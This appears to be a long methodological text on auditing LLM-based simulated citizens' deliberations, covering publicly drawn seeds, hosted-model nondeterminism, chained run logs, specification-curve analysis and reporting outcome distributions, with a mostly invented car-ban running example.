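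Organisers of citizens' assemblies sometimes select panels by public lottery. Software first builds a numbered list of, say, 1,000 possible panels from the volunteers, each panel with the right mix of age, sex and region. Someone then draws three digits in public to select one. The audience can see that nobody chose the number, but has to examine the software and the quotas to judge whether the list was fair. A public draw of seeds has the same limit, because the operator still chooses the simulation's configuration.

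Researchers have begun to use beacons too. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026) includes an experiment on world models, AI systems that learn to predict the consequences of actions. The researchers hashed their protocol on 8 November 2026, took their master seed from a drand value due early the next morning, and posted the results on 10 November. Waiting for the drand value barely delayed the work.

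The closest precedent for hosted language models is Panossian's (2026) *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, which tested whether two OpenAI models turn a psychological theory into more similar programs if they receive it as labelled instructions instead of ordinary prose. Panossian sealed the plan, then used a NIST value due two hours after a reference value to decide which requests got which format. The program could fetch that value only once, and the trial would have stopped if the fetch or the signature check had failed. The experiment didn't support the hypothesis, but Panossian published it and disclosed that three earlier attempts to seal the plan had been abandoned.

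### Why the same seed can produce different words

The last step of the procedure assumes that a given seed always produces the same run. On a hosted model it often doesn't, because computers round after every addition, and the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with the two small numbers, it gets 0.008 and then 1.01. If it starts with 1.00, it rounds 1.004 back to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00.

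A language model adds up millions of such numbers for each word. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that hosted models vary even at temperature zero, because the server processes many customers' requests in batches and the batch size affects the calculation. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost tied words the model picks, which is enough to change the rest of a deliberation.

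Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, measured how often this changes a result. They gave AI agents 400 tasks, each with a planted malicious instruction, and recorded whether each attack succeeded. The seed determined the order in which an agent saw its tools. They set the temperature to zero for the models they hosted.

| How the model ran | Outcomes that changed on a rerun |
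|---|---|
| Own server, one request at a time, same seed | 0% |
| Own server, batched requests, same seed | 1.4% to 6.3% |
| Own server, batched requests, different seed | 6.7% to 15.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon through Google's service, identical run | 8.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash through Google's service, identical run | 13.8% |

Even the result in the first row holds only within one running copy of the server program. In another test, two copies started with identical settings differed on 116 of 397 outcomes. Bounite and Iklassov suspect that the copies had selected different calculation routines at startup.

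Short answers seem to be more stable than long texts. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports a test in which five hosted models built to choose between two options each received 50 questions twice. Four made the same choice every time, and the fifth did so in 96% of cases. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that a hosted model, sent the same prompt repeatedly, returned different text but the same verdict. The researchers therefore published the raw outputs and told others to expect the same verdicts and rates from a rerun, but not the same wording.

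The worst consequence for run selection is that an operator can shop among repeats of a single seed. Suppose repeats of one seed have a standard deviation of 2 points. An operator who executes each of the 100 publicly seeded runs ten times and keeps the highest result for each seed raises the average from 48% to about 51%. Under the model plan, that changes the conclusion from a majority against the ban to a majority in favour. Every published seed would be correct, and a lower result on a rerun would prove little, because hosted models are known to vary.

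### Making runs repeatable

An operator who hosts an open-weight model can avoid most of this. Colmenero-Fernández and Ortega Alvarado (2026), in *Deterministic Narrative Gravity*, simulated a conversation between a warrior and a blacksmith in Iron Age Iberia. They set the temperature to zero and reloaded the model before every call. Repeated runs then had identical hashes, even on two separate machines with Nvidia H100 graphics chips. When they left the model in memory between calls, repeated runs soon diverged. A different type of chip also produced different text from the second turn on. A plan for a simulated deliberation should therefore fix the chip, the software versions and the server settings as well as the model.

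Processing one request at a time is slow, so engineers at Thinking Machines Lab wrote "batch-invariant" calculation routines, whose results don't depend on the batch. Two widely used server programs, vLLM and SGLang, now offer modes based on them. These modes were slow at first. In January, *LLM-42* (2026) reported that a single request for repeatable output could cut the speed of a whole batch by 56%. By August, *CoRun* (2026) had presented a different technique that produced 15% to 324% more text in the same time than batch-invariant routines. In November, *Detent* (2026) described batch-invariant serving at close to normal speed. Speed is therefore no longer a strong reason for operators with their own machines to go without repeatable output, but customers of a commercial service can't change these settings themselves.

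Resuming a crashed run also needs care, because a program that reloads a saved state with the original seed may restart the generator's sequence of random numbers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment and continued them this way. At one rate of random errors in the environment, 9 of the 24 continuations differed from the original run, and at another rate, 20 did. The restored copies all agreed with each other, so comparing them would not have revealed the fault. When they also restored the generator's position in its sequence, all 24 continuations matched the original.

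The model plan avoids this by restarting a crashed run instead of continuing it. The operator can also give each request its own seed, so that repeating one request doesn't shift the random numbers for all the requests after it. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the seed for an item is the run's seed times 100,000 plus ten times the item's number, so item 7 of a run with seed 11 gets 1,100,070.

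### Checking that the output came from the stated model

An operator could also publish the right seeds but secretly use another model or add a line to the prompt. If the system is fully repeatable, a checker can rerun a few transcripts and compare them character by character. *DiFR* (2025) presents a method for systems that are only nearly repeatable. The checker has a trusted copy of the model predict each word from the same preceding text and seed. Because the seed fixes the random part of the choice, a transcript from the declared model and prompt can differ only slightly from these predictions, while one from a different model soon differs more.

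The researchers tested whether this method could detect quantization, which means storing a model's numbers with fewer digits to save money. With 300 tokens of output, it distinguished a model reduced to four bits per number from the original almost perfectly. Three speeches of about 100 tokens each in a simulated deliberation would provide that much output.

The checker needs the model's weights, so outsiders can check transcripts from open-weight models but not from GPT-6 or Claude. The check also does not show how many runs the operator executed, because a transcript that the operator picked as the best of fifty is as genuine as the other 49.

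### Recording every run

A log of all runs lets a checker count them. The program should write one entry when a run starts, with its number, seed, time and configuration hash, and another when it ends, with the result and a hash of the transcript. If the operator stops a run early, the log will then show a start entry with no matching end entry.

Each log entry can include a hash of the previous one, as each NIST value does, so that deletions are visible. If someone removes entry 40, the hash in entry 41 no longer matches the entry before it. The operator could still recompute the chain from entry 41 onwards, so the program should regularly send the latest hash to someone outside, such as the council that commissioned the simulation. Public logs of the certificates that identify secure websites already use the same principle.

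A chained log shows that nobody removed an entry, but it can't reveal a run that the program never recorded. For a hosted model, the provider's usage records can partly check for missing runs. One run of the car-ban plan involves 1,494 speeches and three surveys of 498 citizens, or 2,988 requests, so 100 logged runs need 298,800. If the provider billed the account for 600,000 requests in the same period, about 100 runs are missing from the log.

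The numbers will never match exactly, because the program repeats requests when an answer is unreadable. If 5% of the survey answers were unreadable, the program would make 7,470 extra requests, enough to hide two complete runs. The log should therefore list each repeat separately. The council should also get the usage records for all of the operator's accounts directly from the provider.

Panossian went further than most by having the software retrieve the provider's own record of every request after the answer arrived, so 320 requests took 960 exchanges. Panossian concedes that outsiders still can't prove how many times the provider ran the model. These records show that the study's requests took place, but an operator could have made others from a second account. If the operator runs the model on their own machines, there is no outside record.

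### Letting someone else execute the runs

The council can avoid much of this by having a third party, such as a university computing centre, carry out the counted runs. The operator hands over the frozen files before the draw. Once the public value is published, the third party carries out all 100 runs and sends the results to everyone at once. The operator can't repeat a seed, stop a disappointing run or choose among outputs, whether or not the model is repeatable.

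This requires trusting whoever executes the runs. Karamuk and colleagues face a similar problem with the servers that record when a data holder registered a dataset. They require receipts from several independent servers, so that backdating fails as long as one server is honest. A council could similarly let each campaign nominate an executor. If both executors use the same type of chip and the same settings, their transcripts should be identical, and one honest executor is enough to expose a manipulated set. The executors should first check on a practice question that their machines produce identical transcripts.

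### Private rehearsals and abandoned projects

These measures don't stop the operator from rehearsing privately, which also weakens ordinary preregistration. With thirty rehearsals of the car-ban simulation, the operator can estimate its average to within about 1.5 points, for less than $20 at the price of GPT-6-luna. The operator then knows roughly what the official 100 runs will show before publishing any hash.

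The council can make rehearsals less informative by withholding an input until the operator has frozen the prompts. Each campaign could then send its final summary directly to the executor, or the council could send the persona file. The operator could still rehearse with invented summaries or similar personas, but would have to guess how well the results will carry over. Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet works the same way.

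An operator can also abandon a project after the draw. The operator gets the public value at the same moment as everyone else, so they can execute the runs within hours, see the result, report a technical failure and start a new project. If each project has only one run, an operator in the running example needs about three projects on average to get a majority in favour. With 100 runs per project, starting again with the same configuration is practically useless.

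Karamuk and colleagues calculate how much hidden restarts weaken an audit. Suppose a dataset of 1,000 items has ten bad ones and auditors inspect a random tenth of it. There is a 35% chance that they see none of the bad items. If a dishonest owner can secretly draw the sample five times and show only the best draw, the chance rises to 88%.

To stop this, the person relying on the audit names it in advance. The servers accept only one registration under that name, and after the draw that person asks them directly what the owner registered. If the owner registered a dataset but can't present the complete results, the audit fails, whatever excuse the owner gives. This rule is strict enough that a real server fault can make an honest audit fail.

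A council could adopt the same rule for the car ban by announcing the project under one name and treating missing results as a failed simulation. The rule only covers runs under that name, so a campaign that runs simulations for its own use can still start again under a different name.

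## Multiverse and specification-curve analysis of a simulation

With publicly drawn seeds and a complete log, readers can trust the average that one configuration produces. But the operator still chose that configuration, possibly after trying others in private.

One remedy is to run every defensible configuration and publish all the results. Social scientists developed this method for data from human participants, where they must choose, for example, whom to exclude and how to calculate a score. Short et al. (2026) observe in *Multicurious*, a guide to the method, that such choices are often defensible but rarely rest on strong theory. The same is true of most choices in a simulated deliberation, since no theory of public opinion specifies, for instance, whether a persona should be a paragraph or a list.

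### One dataset, many results

Steegen et al. (2016) proposed the method in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. Researchers rarely analyse raw answers. They first exclude some participants, sort others into groups and combine questions into scores, and each step has several reasonable options. Every combination of options produces its own dataset and possibly its own conclusion. In a multiverse analysis, researchers run the same test on every dataset.

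Steegen et al. used as their example the research on ovulation and voting that Gelman and Loken had criticised, which covered 275 women in a first study and 502 in a second. They identified five choices, including which days of the cycle count as fertile and which women count as single. For the fertile days they found five definitions, all from papers by the same lead researcher. After they removed contradictory combinations of choices, they had 120 datasets for the first study and 210 for the second.

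The original paper reported that fertile days made single women less religious and women in relationships more religious, with a p-value of 0.012 in the first study. Only 7 of the 120 datasets for that study gave a significant result. In the second study, 42% of the 210 datasets gave a significant result for religiosity and 46% for voting preference.

Steegen et al. then arranged the p-values in a grid to see which choices mattered. For attitudes on social issues, the result depended heavily on how they classified women who had ticked "dating or involved with only one partner". The effect was nearly always significant when these women counted as single and disappeared when they counted as being in a relationship. A clearer question would have removed that choice and cut the number of datasets to 40 and 70. Preregistration would not have helped in the same way, because it fixes one combination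 in advance and leaves the results of all the others unknown.

### The specification curve and its joint test

*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) turned a similar idea into a three-step procedure. Researchers list the reasonable analyses (called specifications), plot all the results, and test them jointly.

A specification belongs on the list if it fits the theory, is statistically valid and doesn't duplicate another one. The researchers sort the results from lowest to highest and plot them as a row of dots. Marks below each dot show which options produced it. If the marks for one option cluster at one end of the curve, that option strongly influences the result.

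Simonsohn and colleagues tried this on a disputed claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because the public takes them less seriously. The journal had printed four critiques, each proposing a different analysis. Simonsohn and colleagues found 1,728 reasonable specifications, with estimates ranging from one death fewer to twelve more for a feminine name. Of these estimates, 1,704 pointed in the predicted direction, but only 37 were significant. Either side could therefore have supported its position with a reasonable analysis, though the critics had far more to choose from.

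All 1,728 specifications use the same storms, so they would tend to agree even if names had no effect. The agreement of 1,704 of them is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. To measure how much agreement chance produces, the researchers shuffled the names among the storms 500 times, which breaks any link between name and deaths, and ran all 1,728 specifications each time. In 425 of the 500 shuffled datasets, at least 37 specifications were significant, which gives a joint p-value of 0.85. The direction of the estimates (p = 0.16) and the median effect (p = 0.46) were also unremarkable.

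Their other example was a field experiment in which researchers answered job advertisements with invented CVs under distinctively Black or other names. All 90 specifications showed fewer callbacks for the Black names, and 85 were significant, a count that shuffled datasets almost never matched (p < 0.002). The agreement in direction was much weaker evidence by itself, because all 90 specifications also agreed in about a quarter of the shuffled datasets. Agreement among a simulation's configurations can likewise be weak evidence when they share one persona file and one pair of summaries.

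### Building the set for the car ban

To apply this to the car ban, the operator first lists every choice that another competent operator might have made differently. Choices with only one good option stay fixed. For example, both campaigns approved the two summaries, so nobody needs to test others. For each remaining choice, the operator records which options to keep and why the others fail.

| Choice | Options kept | Option dropped | Reason |
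|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Open-weight models A, B and C | Model D | 12% of its answers to a practice question were unreadable |
| Persona | One line, or a short paragraph with the same facts | No persona | Every citizen would be the same |
| Prompt for the first speech | With or without a reminder of the citizen's answer in the first survey | An order to defend that answer to the end | Nobody could change sides |
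| Rounds of discussion | Three or five | Four | Redundant |

The reviewers should decide on these exclusions using the practice question, before anyone has seen an answer about cars. Otherwise, they may exclude model D as "unreliable" because they didn't like its result.

Crossing the remaining options gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 configurations. At 30 runs each, that makes 720 runs, which would cost about $440 at GPT-6-luna's price. The operator can number the runs from 1 to 720 in the seed formula, which gives each its own publicly drawn seed.

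These are the invented results, as average support for the ban over 30 seeds. The model plan's configuration is the top left cell.

| Model and first speech | One line, 3 rounds | One line, 5 rounds | Paragraph, 3 rounds | Paragraph, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, no reminder | 48% | 47% | 49% | 48% |
| A, reminder | 54% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| B, no reminder | 43% | 42% | 45% | 44% |
| B, reminder | 53% | 52% | 55% | 54% |
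| C, no reminder | 42% | 41% | 44% | 43% |
| C, reminder | 46% | 45% | 47% | 46% |

If single runs have a standard deviation of 4 points, each average is accurate to within about 1.4 points. Under the plan's verdict rule, eight configurations show a majority in favour, 15 a majority against, and one no clear majority.

All eight majorities in favour come from the reminder combined with model A or B. The reminder adds 6.7 points on average, but 10 with model B and only 3.5 with model C. Describing the citizens in a paragraph raises support by 1.7 points, and adding two rounds of discussion lowers it by 1 point. The campaigns therefore have much more reason to argue about the reminder than about the number of rounds.

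### Separating configurations from seeds

The 24 averages have a standard deviation of 4.8 points, or a variance of 23.1. Part of this is seed noise, because 30 runs don't determine an average exactly. If single runs of one configuration have variance $\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}$ and each configuration gets $m$ seeds, then

$$\text{variance of the averages} \approx \sigma^2_{\text{config}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{m}$$

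where $\sigma^2_{\text{config}}$ is the variance that would remain with unlimited seeds. The operator estimates $\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}$ by calculating the variance within each configuration and averaging the 24 figures. Here it is 16, so the noise contributes 16/30, or about 0.5, and subtracting it leaves 22.6. Someone who picked a configuration and a seed at random would get a result with a variance of 22.6 + 16 = 38.6, of which the configuration accounts for 59%.

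The correction is tiny with 30 seeds per configuration but essential with one. Suppose the choices had no effect and every configuration averaged 48%. One run of each would still give results from about 40% to 56%, nearly the same range as in the table. The operator would sort them into a convincing curve and explain differences between its two ends that were only noise. A published specification curve of a simulation therefore needs at least two seeds per configuration, so that readers can tell how much of the slope is noise.

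The correction assumes that every configuration has its own seeds. An operator can instead use the same 30 seeds for all of them, so that each configuration gets the same draws of citizens. This makes comparisons between two configurations more precise, because the random variation from the shared draws cancels out, but subtracting the full 16/30 would then remove too much.

The operator can also use shuffling here, by repeatedly assigning the 720 results to the 24 configurations at random and recalculating the averages. The shuffled averages would have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, compared with 4.8 in the table, so the configurations clearly differ. Simonsohn and colleagues asked whether the results as a whole are compatible with no effect. That question is less useful for a headline percentage, because with enough runs even a trivial difference from 50% becomes significant.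 It suits simulated experiments better. To test whether reading the opponents' summary first changes people's minds, for example, the operator can shuffle the record of who read which summary first and recalculate the effect in every configuration.

Ten choices with two options each give 1,024 configurations, and running each with 30 seeds would take more than 30,000 runs. Simonsohn and colleagues recommend running a random subset when the full set is too large, and the public draw can select it. If the budget allows 3,000 runs, 1,000 configurations with three seeds each show the overall spread better than 100 configurations with 30 seeds each. But with only three seeds, each configuration's average is uncertain by more than 2 points, so the operator shouldn't use these runs to draw conclusions about individual configurations.

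### What Cummins found in silicon samples

Real silicon samples can vary far more than this invented one. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) had language models play each of 85 people who had completed two psychological questionnaires. One measured belief in a just world, the belief that people get what they deserve. The other compared gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. Cummins varied four choices: the model (nine in total), the temperature or reasoning effort, how much information about the person the prompt included, and whether the model received the questions all together, one questionnaire at a time or one by one. This gave 252 configurations and 21,420 simulated participants.

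The two scores had a correlation of 0.26 among the real people, but in the silicon samples the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. Depending on the configuration, a researcher could have reported that people who believe in a just world strongly prefer white Americans, moderately prefer Black Americans, or prefer neither.

Small changes affected the result. GPT-3.5 gave the closest match of all, 0.24, at a temperature of 1, with a detailed description of each person and one question at a time. Raising the temperature to 1.5 gave −0.18, and lowering it to 0.5 gave 0.00.

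Cummins ran each configuration once, so some of the spread must be noise. To limit the noise, he separately analyzed the 31 usable configurations with a temperature of zero. Their correlations covered the full range from −0.40 to 0.78, with a standard deviation of 0.37. Drawing a new sample of 85 people would change a correlation by about 0.1. Even if rerunning a configuration added that much noise, removing it would leave a standard deviation of 0.36, so nearly all the spread comes from the configurations.

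The human benchmark is less reliable. With only 85 people, the 95% confidence interval for the true correlation runs from 0.05 to 0.45. Cummins repeatedly split the people in half and used one half to predict the correlation in the other. The typical error was 0.24, hardly better than the silicon samples' 0.26. The configuration that most often beat the human half gave the model no information about the person, so it wasn't simulating specific individuals.

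A configuration that did well on one test often did badly on another. Configurations that ranked people more accurately by their belief in a just world tended to be slightly worse at reproducing the correlation. An operator therefore can't rely on the best configuration from somebody else's study for a different question.

Cummins's second study re-examined a 2023 paper by Argyle and colleagues, who had given GPT-3 most of an American voter's survey answers and asked it to predict the missing one. They compared how strongly the answers were related to each other in the real and simulated data, and found a correlation of 0.72 between the two patterns. Cummins repeated the exercise with 500 of the voters and 66 configurations. He could not analyse 13 of the configurations, mainly because models refused to guess a person's sex, age or race. Among the other 53, the correlation with the human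 pattern ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58.

Some of those 53 configurations had very few complete simulated respondents, in one case only six. Among those with at least 100, agreement still ranged from 0.23 to 0.78. When he dropped sex, age and race from the list of answers to predict, all 66 configurations were usable, and agreement ranged from 0.01 to 0.86. Argyle and colleagues could have reported strong agreement or almost none with the same voters and the same basic method.

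### Choosing a configuration on half the data

If some human answers exist, an operator can use them to choose a configuration. The best match among many will be partly due to luck, so Cummins recommends randomly dividing the people into a calibration half, for choosing the configuration, and a confirmation half, for testing it.

He tried this with both studies.

| | Calibration half | Confirmation half |
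|---|---|---|
| 85 people: correlation in the human data | 0.165 | 0.357 |
| 85 people: correlation from the chosen configuration | 0.169 | −0.02 |
| 500 voters: agreement of the chosen configuration with the human pattern | 0.88 | 0.80 |

In the small sample, the winning configuration matched the calibration half almost perfectly but missed by 0.38 on the other half. The human correlation more than doubled between the halves, so the configuration had been selected for matching a number that was mostly noise. With more than 200 candidates, one was bound to come close. In the larger sample, the selected configuration also matched the other half well.

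Cummins concludes that operators need a large calibration sample, and asks why someone who has collected one still needs the simulation. For the car ban, the city's household survey could be that sample if it asked about related matters such as parking charges or bus lanes. If a configuration predicted the answers about parking charges well, that would be encouraging, but it wouldn't prove that the configuration is right about a car ban. The configuration Cummins found best for the voters, GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5, did worse than most on the two psychological questionnaires.

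### The format of a persona

Cummins warns that his results may not carry over to simulations in which agents interact. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested such simulations in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*. In one, two copies of GPT-5.2 played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

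Both players had the same persona, which told them to maximise their long-term payoff, look for patterns to exploit in the opponent and stay competitive. The players cooperated in 98.2% of rounds when the researchers wrote the persona as two sentences of prose, and in 23.0% when they wrote it as a bulleted list. The drop of 75.2 points is an average over 30 pairs of runs with matching seeds, with a 95% confidence interval from 62 to 88 points, so chance differences between seeds can't explain it.

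The two texts differ slightly, since the list has a separate line telling the player to stay strategic and competitive. But when a third version put the same lines into a table, the players cooperated about 97% of the time, so the layout must have mattered.

The largest difference between formats was 77.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Changing the game's description moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by up to 19 points, and changing how the record of earlier rounds was laid out moved it by up to 6. Developers have since replaced all four models with newer ones, which may react differently.

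Interaction made some of these effects larger and others smaller. Switching from prose to a list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average against opponents that followed a fixed rule, and by 75 when it played a copy of itself. Switching from prose to a table changed it by 59 points against fixed opponents and by 1 point between copies. An operator who tests persona formats on a questionnaire therefore can't assume the effect will be the same size after three rounds of discussion.

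Findings about which settings matter may also be unstable. Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network of 100 users arguing about AI regulation, and measured how far users interacted with others who shared their opinion. With GPT-5.2, this depended on how often users became active, and showing them ten posts instead of five made no clear difference. A few months earlier, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) had reported the opposite for the same model, with the number of posts having an effect and activity having none. Both papers used 30 runs per condition. An operator who wants to leave a choice out of the set because an earlier study found it harmless should first check it in the new simulation.

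### The audit card

Both papers propose a five-step form called the Social Simulation Audit Card, which links the claim an operator wants to make to the choices that could overturn it.

1. State the claim, what it is for and how far it should generalise.
2. Classify each choice by whether it has a counterpart in the real world. In the social network, who is connected to whom has one. The layout of a persona doesn't.
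3. Register the alternatives to test, the number of runs and the criterion for saying that the claim survived.
4. Report the size and uncertainty of every effect.
5. Limit the claim to the conditions under which it held.

The result is one of four verdicts. A claim is robust if it holds in every test, and scope-limited if it holds only under some real-world conditions. It is implementation-sensitive if it depends on choices with no real-world counterpart, and inconclusive if the tests were too few or too imprecise. Ye and colleagues judged the claim that GPT-5.2's players cooperate stably to be implementation-sensitive. The claim that their social network formed echo chambers was judged inconclusive, because they had not fixed in advance how much sorting by opinion would count as an echo chamber.

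Suppose the claim is that the simulated citizens show no majority in favour of the car ban. This holds in all 12 configurations without the reminder, but fails for models A and B with it. If the reviewers regard the reminder as a real condition, since people do remember what they told a survey, the claim is scope-limited to discussions without one. If they regard it as prompt wording, the claim is implementation-sensitive. The first verdict sounds much better, so the reviewers have to classify the reminder before they see the results.

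Ye and colleagues would require the least testing of simulations that only suggest hypotheses, more of those that explain why something happens, and the most of those that inform policy. They accept that nobody can test everything, and advise starting with the choices closest to the claim, trying several options instead of two, and using several models before generalizing about language models. They also advise operators to list the choices they did not test. They respond to the objection that every empirical method is sensitive to such choices by arguing that other fields have developed routines for dealing with this and that simulations need their own.

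### How a set of configurations can mislead

An operator can select the set of configurations just as they could select a single one, and still publish a full specification curve for that set. In the car-ban table, someone who wants a majority in favour could drop model C for some technical reason and declare the reminder essential. All eight remaining configurations then show a majority in favour, with an average of 54%. An opponent who considers the reminder artificial could exclude it, which leaves 12 configurations, none with a majority in favour, and an average of 44.7%.

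Padding the set with equivalent configurations can also shift the results. If the operator includes five wordings of the reminder that all have the same effect, the set grows from 24 configurations to 72, the share with a majority in favour rises from 33% to 56%, and the overall average rises from 48% to 50.2%. This is why Simonsohn and colleagues exclude duplicates, although people can disagree about what counts as one.

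Poor configurations can also hide a correct result. With the added prompt line, most models in the Shin-Kori simulations produced a majority for resuming construction, as in the real panel. If half the configurations in a set had lacked that line, the better ones would have looked like exceptions. A critic can therefore discredit a simulation by adding weak configurations until the results scatter. Steegen et al. want every plausible option in the set, but add that variation across a choice is uninformative when one option is clearly right. In a simulation without human answers for comparison, nobody knows which option is right.

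The average over all configurations does not estimate what the public thinks either. The six Shin-Kori models averaged 41.5% after the debate, far below the real panel's result. All of them erred in the same direction, so averaging could not cancel the error. In the first study by Cummins, the average over all configurations was 0.21, close to the human 0.26, but the method does not guarantee that. The average also depends on how many options the operator listed for each choice. Steegen et al. suggest averaging p-values across a multiverse as a rough guide to what a preregistered study with randomly chosen options would find, but only where all the options seem plausible.

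Simonsohn and colleagues concede that no method can remove judgement, because only experts can decide which analyses are valid, and experts disagree. Publishing the set of configurations at least lets readers see whether two people disagree about which ones are reasonable or have merely reported different results from the same set. Simonsohn and colleagues also argue that a whole family of analyses is harder to select unnoticed than a single analysis.

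They recommend preregistering the set, as do Cummins and the audit card. Private trial runs before preregistration weaken this safeguard, as they do for a single plan. One run of each of the 24 configurations is enough to reveal the effect of the reminder, and the full set costs about $15 at GPT-6-luna's price.

The council can make this harder by letting opponents nominate configurations. Each campaign might propose four, with written reasons, and the neutral statistician could reject a configuration only for faults that show up on the practice question. The executor would then run all the accepted configurations under publicly drawn seeds. Critics need rules too, since people who repeat a study have as much freedom as those who did it first. Bryan et al. (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, describe how replicators can use that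 freedom to make a sound finding appear to fail, and consider preregistration an inadequate remedy.

Both campaigns will probably test configurations in private and nominate the ones that suit them best. The report should therefore show the nominated configurations separately from the agreed set and leave them out of any average. Readers can then see how far each side could push the result by choosing the configuration. If even the supporters' four nominations give a majority against the ban, the supporters can hardly blame that result on the operator's choices.

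## Reporting the distribution of outcomes

After the counted runs of the car-ban simulation finish, the operator has 100 results for the registered configuration. The operator can publish the outcome distribution, which shows every result and how often it occurred across all runs. Publishing only one result, or only the average, would hide how much the answer depends on the seed.

### A model report

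This report follows the rules of the model plan. The figures are invented to match the running example.

| Item | What the operator publishes |
|---|---|
| Headline | Majority against: on average, 52% of simulated citizens oppose closing the city centre to private cars and 48% support it. |
| Runs | 100 planned, 100 completed, none excluded. Two crashed and restarted with the same seed. |
| Size of each run | 498 simulated citizens in 83 rooms of six |
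| Average support | 48%, with a 95% interval from 47% to 49% |
| Spread | The middle 90% of runs ended between about 41% and 55%. |
| Majorities | 31 of 100 runs ended with a majority in favour. |
| Rooms | In an average run, 20 rooms ended unanimously against and 17 unanimously in favour. |
| Other results | Average support after the summaries was 49%. Of 49,800 final answers, 212 were unreadable. |
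| Other configurations | Averages ranged from 41% to 56%. One added line, reminding citizens of their first answer, raised this configuration from 48% to 54%. |
| Comparison with people | None. No residents have answered this question. |
| Full results | A link to a file with the seed, result and transcripts of every run, and to the plan with its list of earlier runs |

Below the table comes a chart in which each dot is one complete run.

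| Support for the ban | Runs | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | ●● | 2 |
| 40% to 42% | ●●●● | 4 |
| 42% to 44% | ●●●●●●●●● | 9 |
| 44% to 46% | ●●●●●●●●●●●●●●● | 15 |
| 46% to 48% | ●●●●●●●●●●●●●●●●●●● | 19 |
| 48% to 50% | ●●●●●●●●●●●●●●●●●●●● | 20 |
| 50% to 52% | ●●●●●●●●●●●●●●● | 15 |
| 52% to 54% | ●●●●●●●●● | 9 |
| 54% to 56% | ●●●●● | 5 |
| Above 56% | ●● | 2 |

Readers can easily confuse the two ranges in the report. The interval from 47% to 49% is for the average over all seeds, and it narrows as the operator adds runs. The range from 41% to 55% covers individual runs and stays about as wide however many runs there are. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020), a review, cites research in which intervals for an average misled people more than intervals for individual outcomes, so a report should never print the narrow interval alone.

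The count of 31 majorities depends on the size of each run, because results vary less between larger runs. With 1,328 rooms per run instead of 83, the count would be about two. A campaign that wants the minority result to look like a realistic possibility therefore has a reason to prefer small runs, and readers need to know the number of rooms to interpret the count.

Missing runs should be reported even when there are few. Morris, White and Crowther (2017), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, advise researchers to look at missing results before calculating anything else, because failures are unlikely to be random. If four of the 100 runs had failed permanently and 31 of the other 96 had shown a majority in favour, the number of majorities across all 100 could be anything from 31 to 35.

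### Monte Carlo error and the number of runs

Another 100 seeds would give slightly different figures. Statisticians call this Monte Carlo error. For an average of $n$ runs, its typical size is the standard error already used to plan the number of runs, the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{n}$. For a share $p$ of runs, such as the share with a majority in favour, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

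The table uses the running example's standard deviation of 4 points. The third column assumes that half the runs show a majority, which is the worst case.

| Runs | Error in average support | Error in the share of runs with a majority | Error in each end of the middle 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.7 points | 9 points | 1.5 points |
| 100 | 0.4 points | 5 points | 0.8 points |
| 1,000 | 0.1 points | 1.6 points | 0.3 points |

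A hundred runs give a precise average but only a rough estimate of how often a majority occurs. If 31 of 100 runs show a majority, the standard error of that share is 4.6 points, so a fresh set of seeds could easily produce 25 or 37. An operator needs up to 625 runs to reduce that error to 2 points, about ten times the 64 needed to reduce the standard error of the average to half a point. With GPT-6-luna, 625 runs would cost about $380.

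The operator should therefore decide which figures the report will contain before choosing the number of runs. Morris and colleagues also advise against printing more digits than the error justifies, so the report should give "48%" rather than "48.13%". In their review of 100 medical statistics articles with simulation studies, 93 did not mention Monte Carlo error. By their count, 87 reported a number of repetitions, and four of those gave a reason for it.

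### When no run looks like the average

Suppose the operator puts all 498 citizens into one assembly instead of 83 rooms, and the early speakers sway the others. In this invented case, 55 runs end near 36% support and 45 end near 63%. The average is still 48%, but no run ends between 45% and 54%.

The plan's rule for the verdict fails here too. The standard deviation is now about 14 points, which gives the average a 95% interval from about 45% to 51%. Under the rule, the headline is "no clear majority", although every run ended with a clear majority for one side. The median, the middle result when all are in order, is no more helpful, because it is about 40% here but would have been about 57% if six more runs had gone the other way.

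Morris and colleagues describe a real case from medical statistics in which a procedure for analysing trials was correct on average, but its estimates formed two peaks on either side of the true value, and almost none were close to it. Anyone who looked only at the average would have missed this.

For the assembly, the operator should report both groups of runs: 55 in 100 averaged 36% support, and the other 45 averaged 63%. The headline can then be that the simulated assembly ends firmly on one side or the other, depending on the seed.

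The plan needs a rule for when a distribution counts as two-peaked, since otherwise the operator could use that label to drop an unwelcome average. One simple test is to count the runs within half a standard deviation of the average. About 38 of 100 runs would fall in that range under a bell curve, and about 29 under a completely flat distribution. If fewer than 20 do, the two groups replace the average in the headline. In the assembly example, about three of 100 runs fall in that range.

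Outcomes within a run can also have two peaks when the distribution across runs has only one. In the model report, the runs form a single peak, but 37 of the 83 rooms in an average run end unanimously, and only about eight end with three citizens on each side. This is why the report has a row for rooms.

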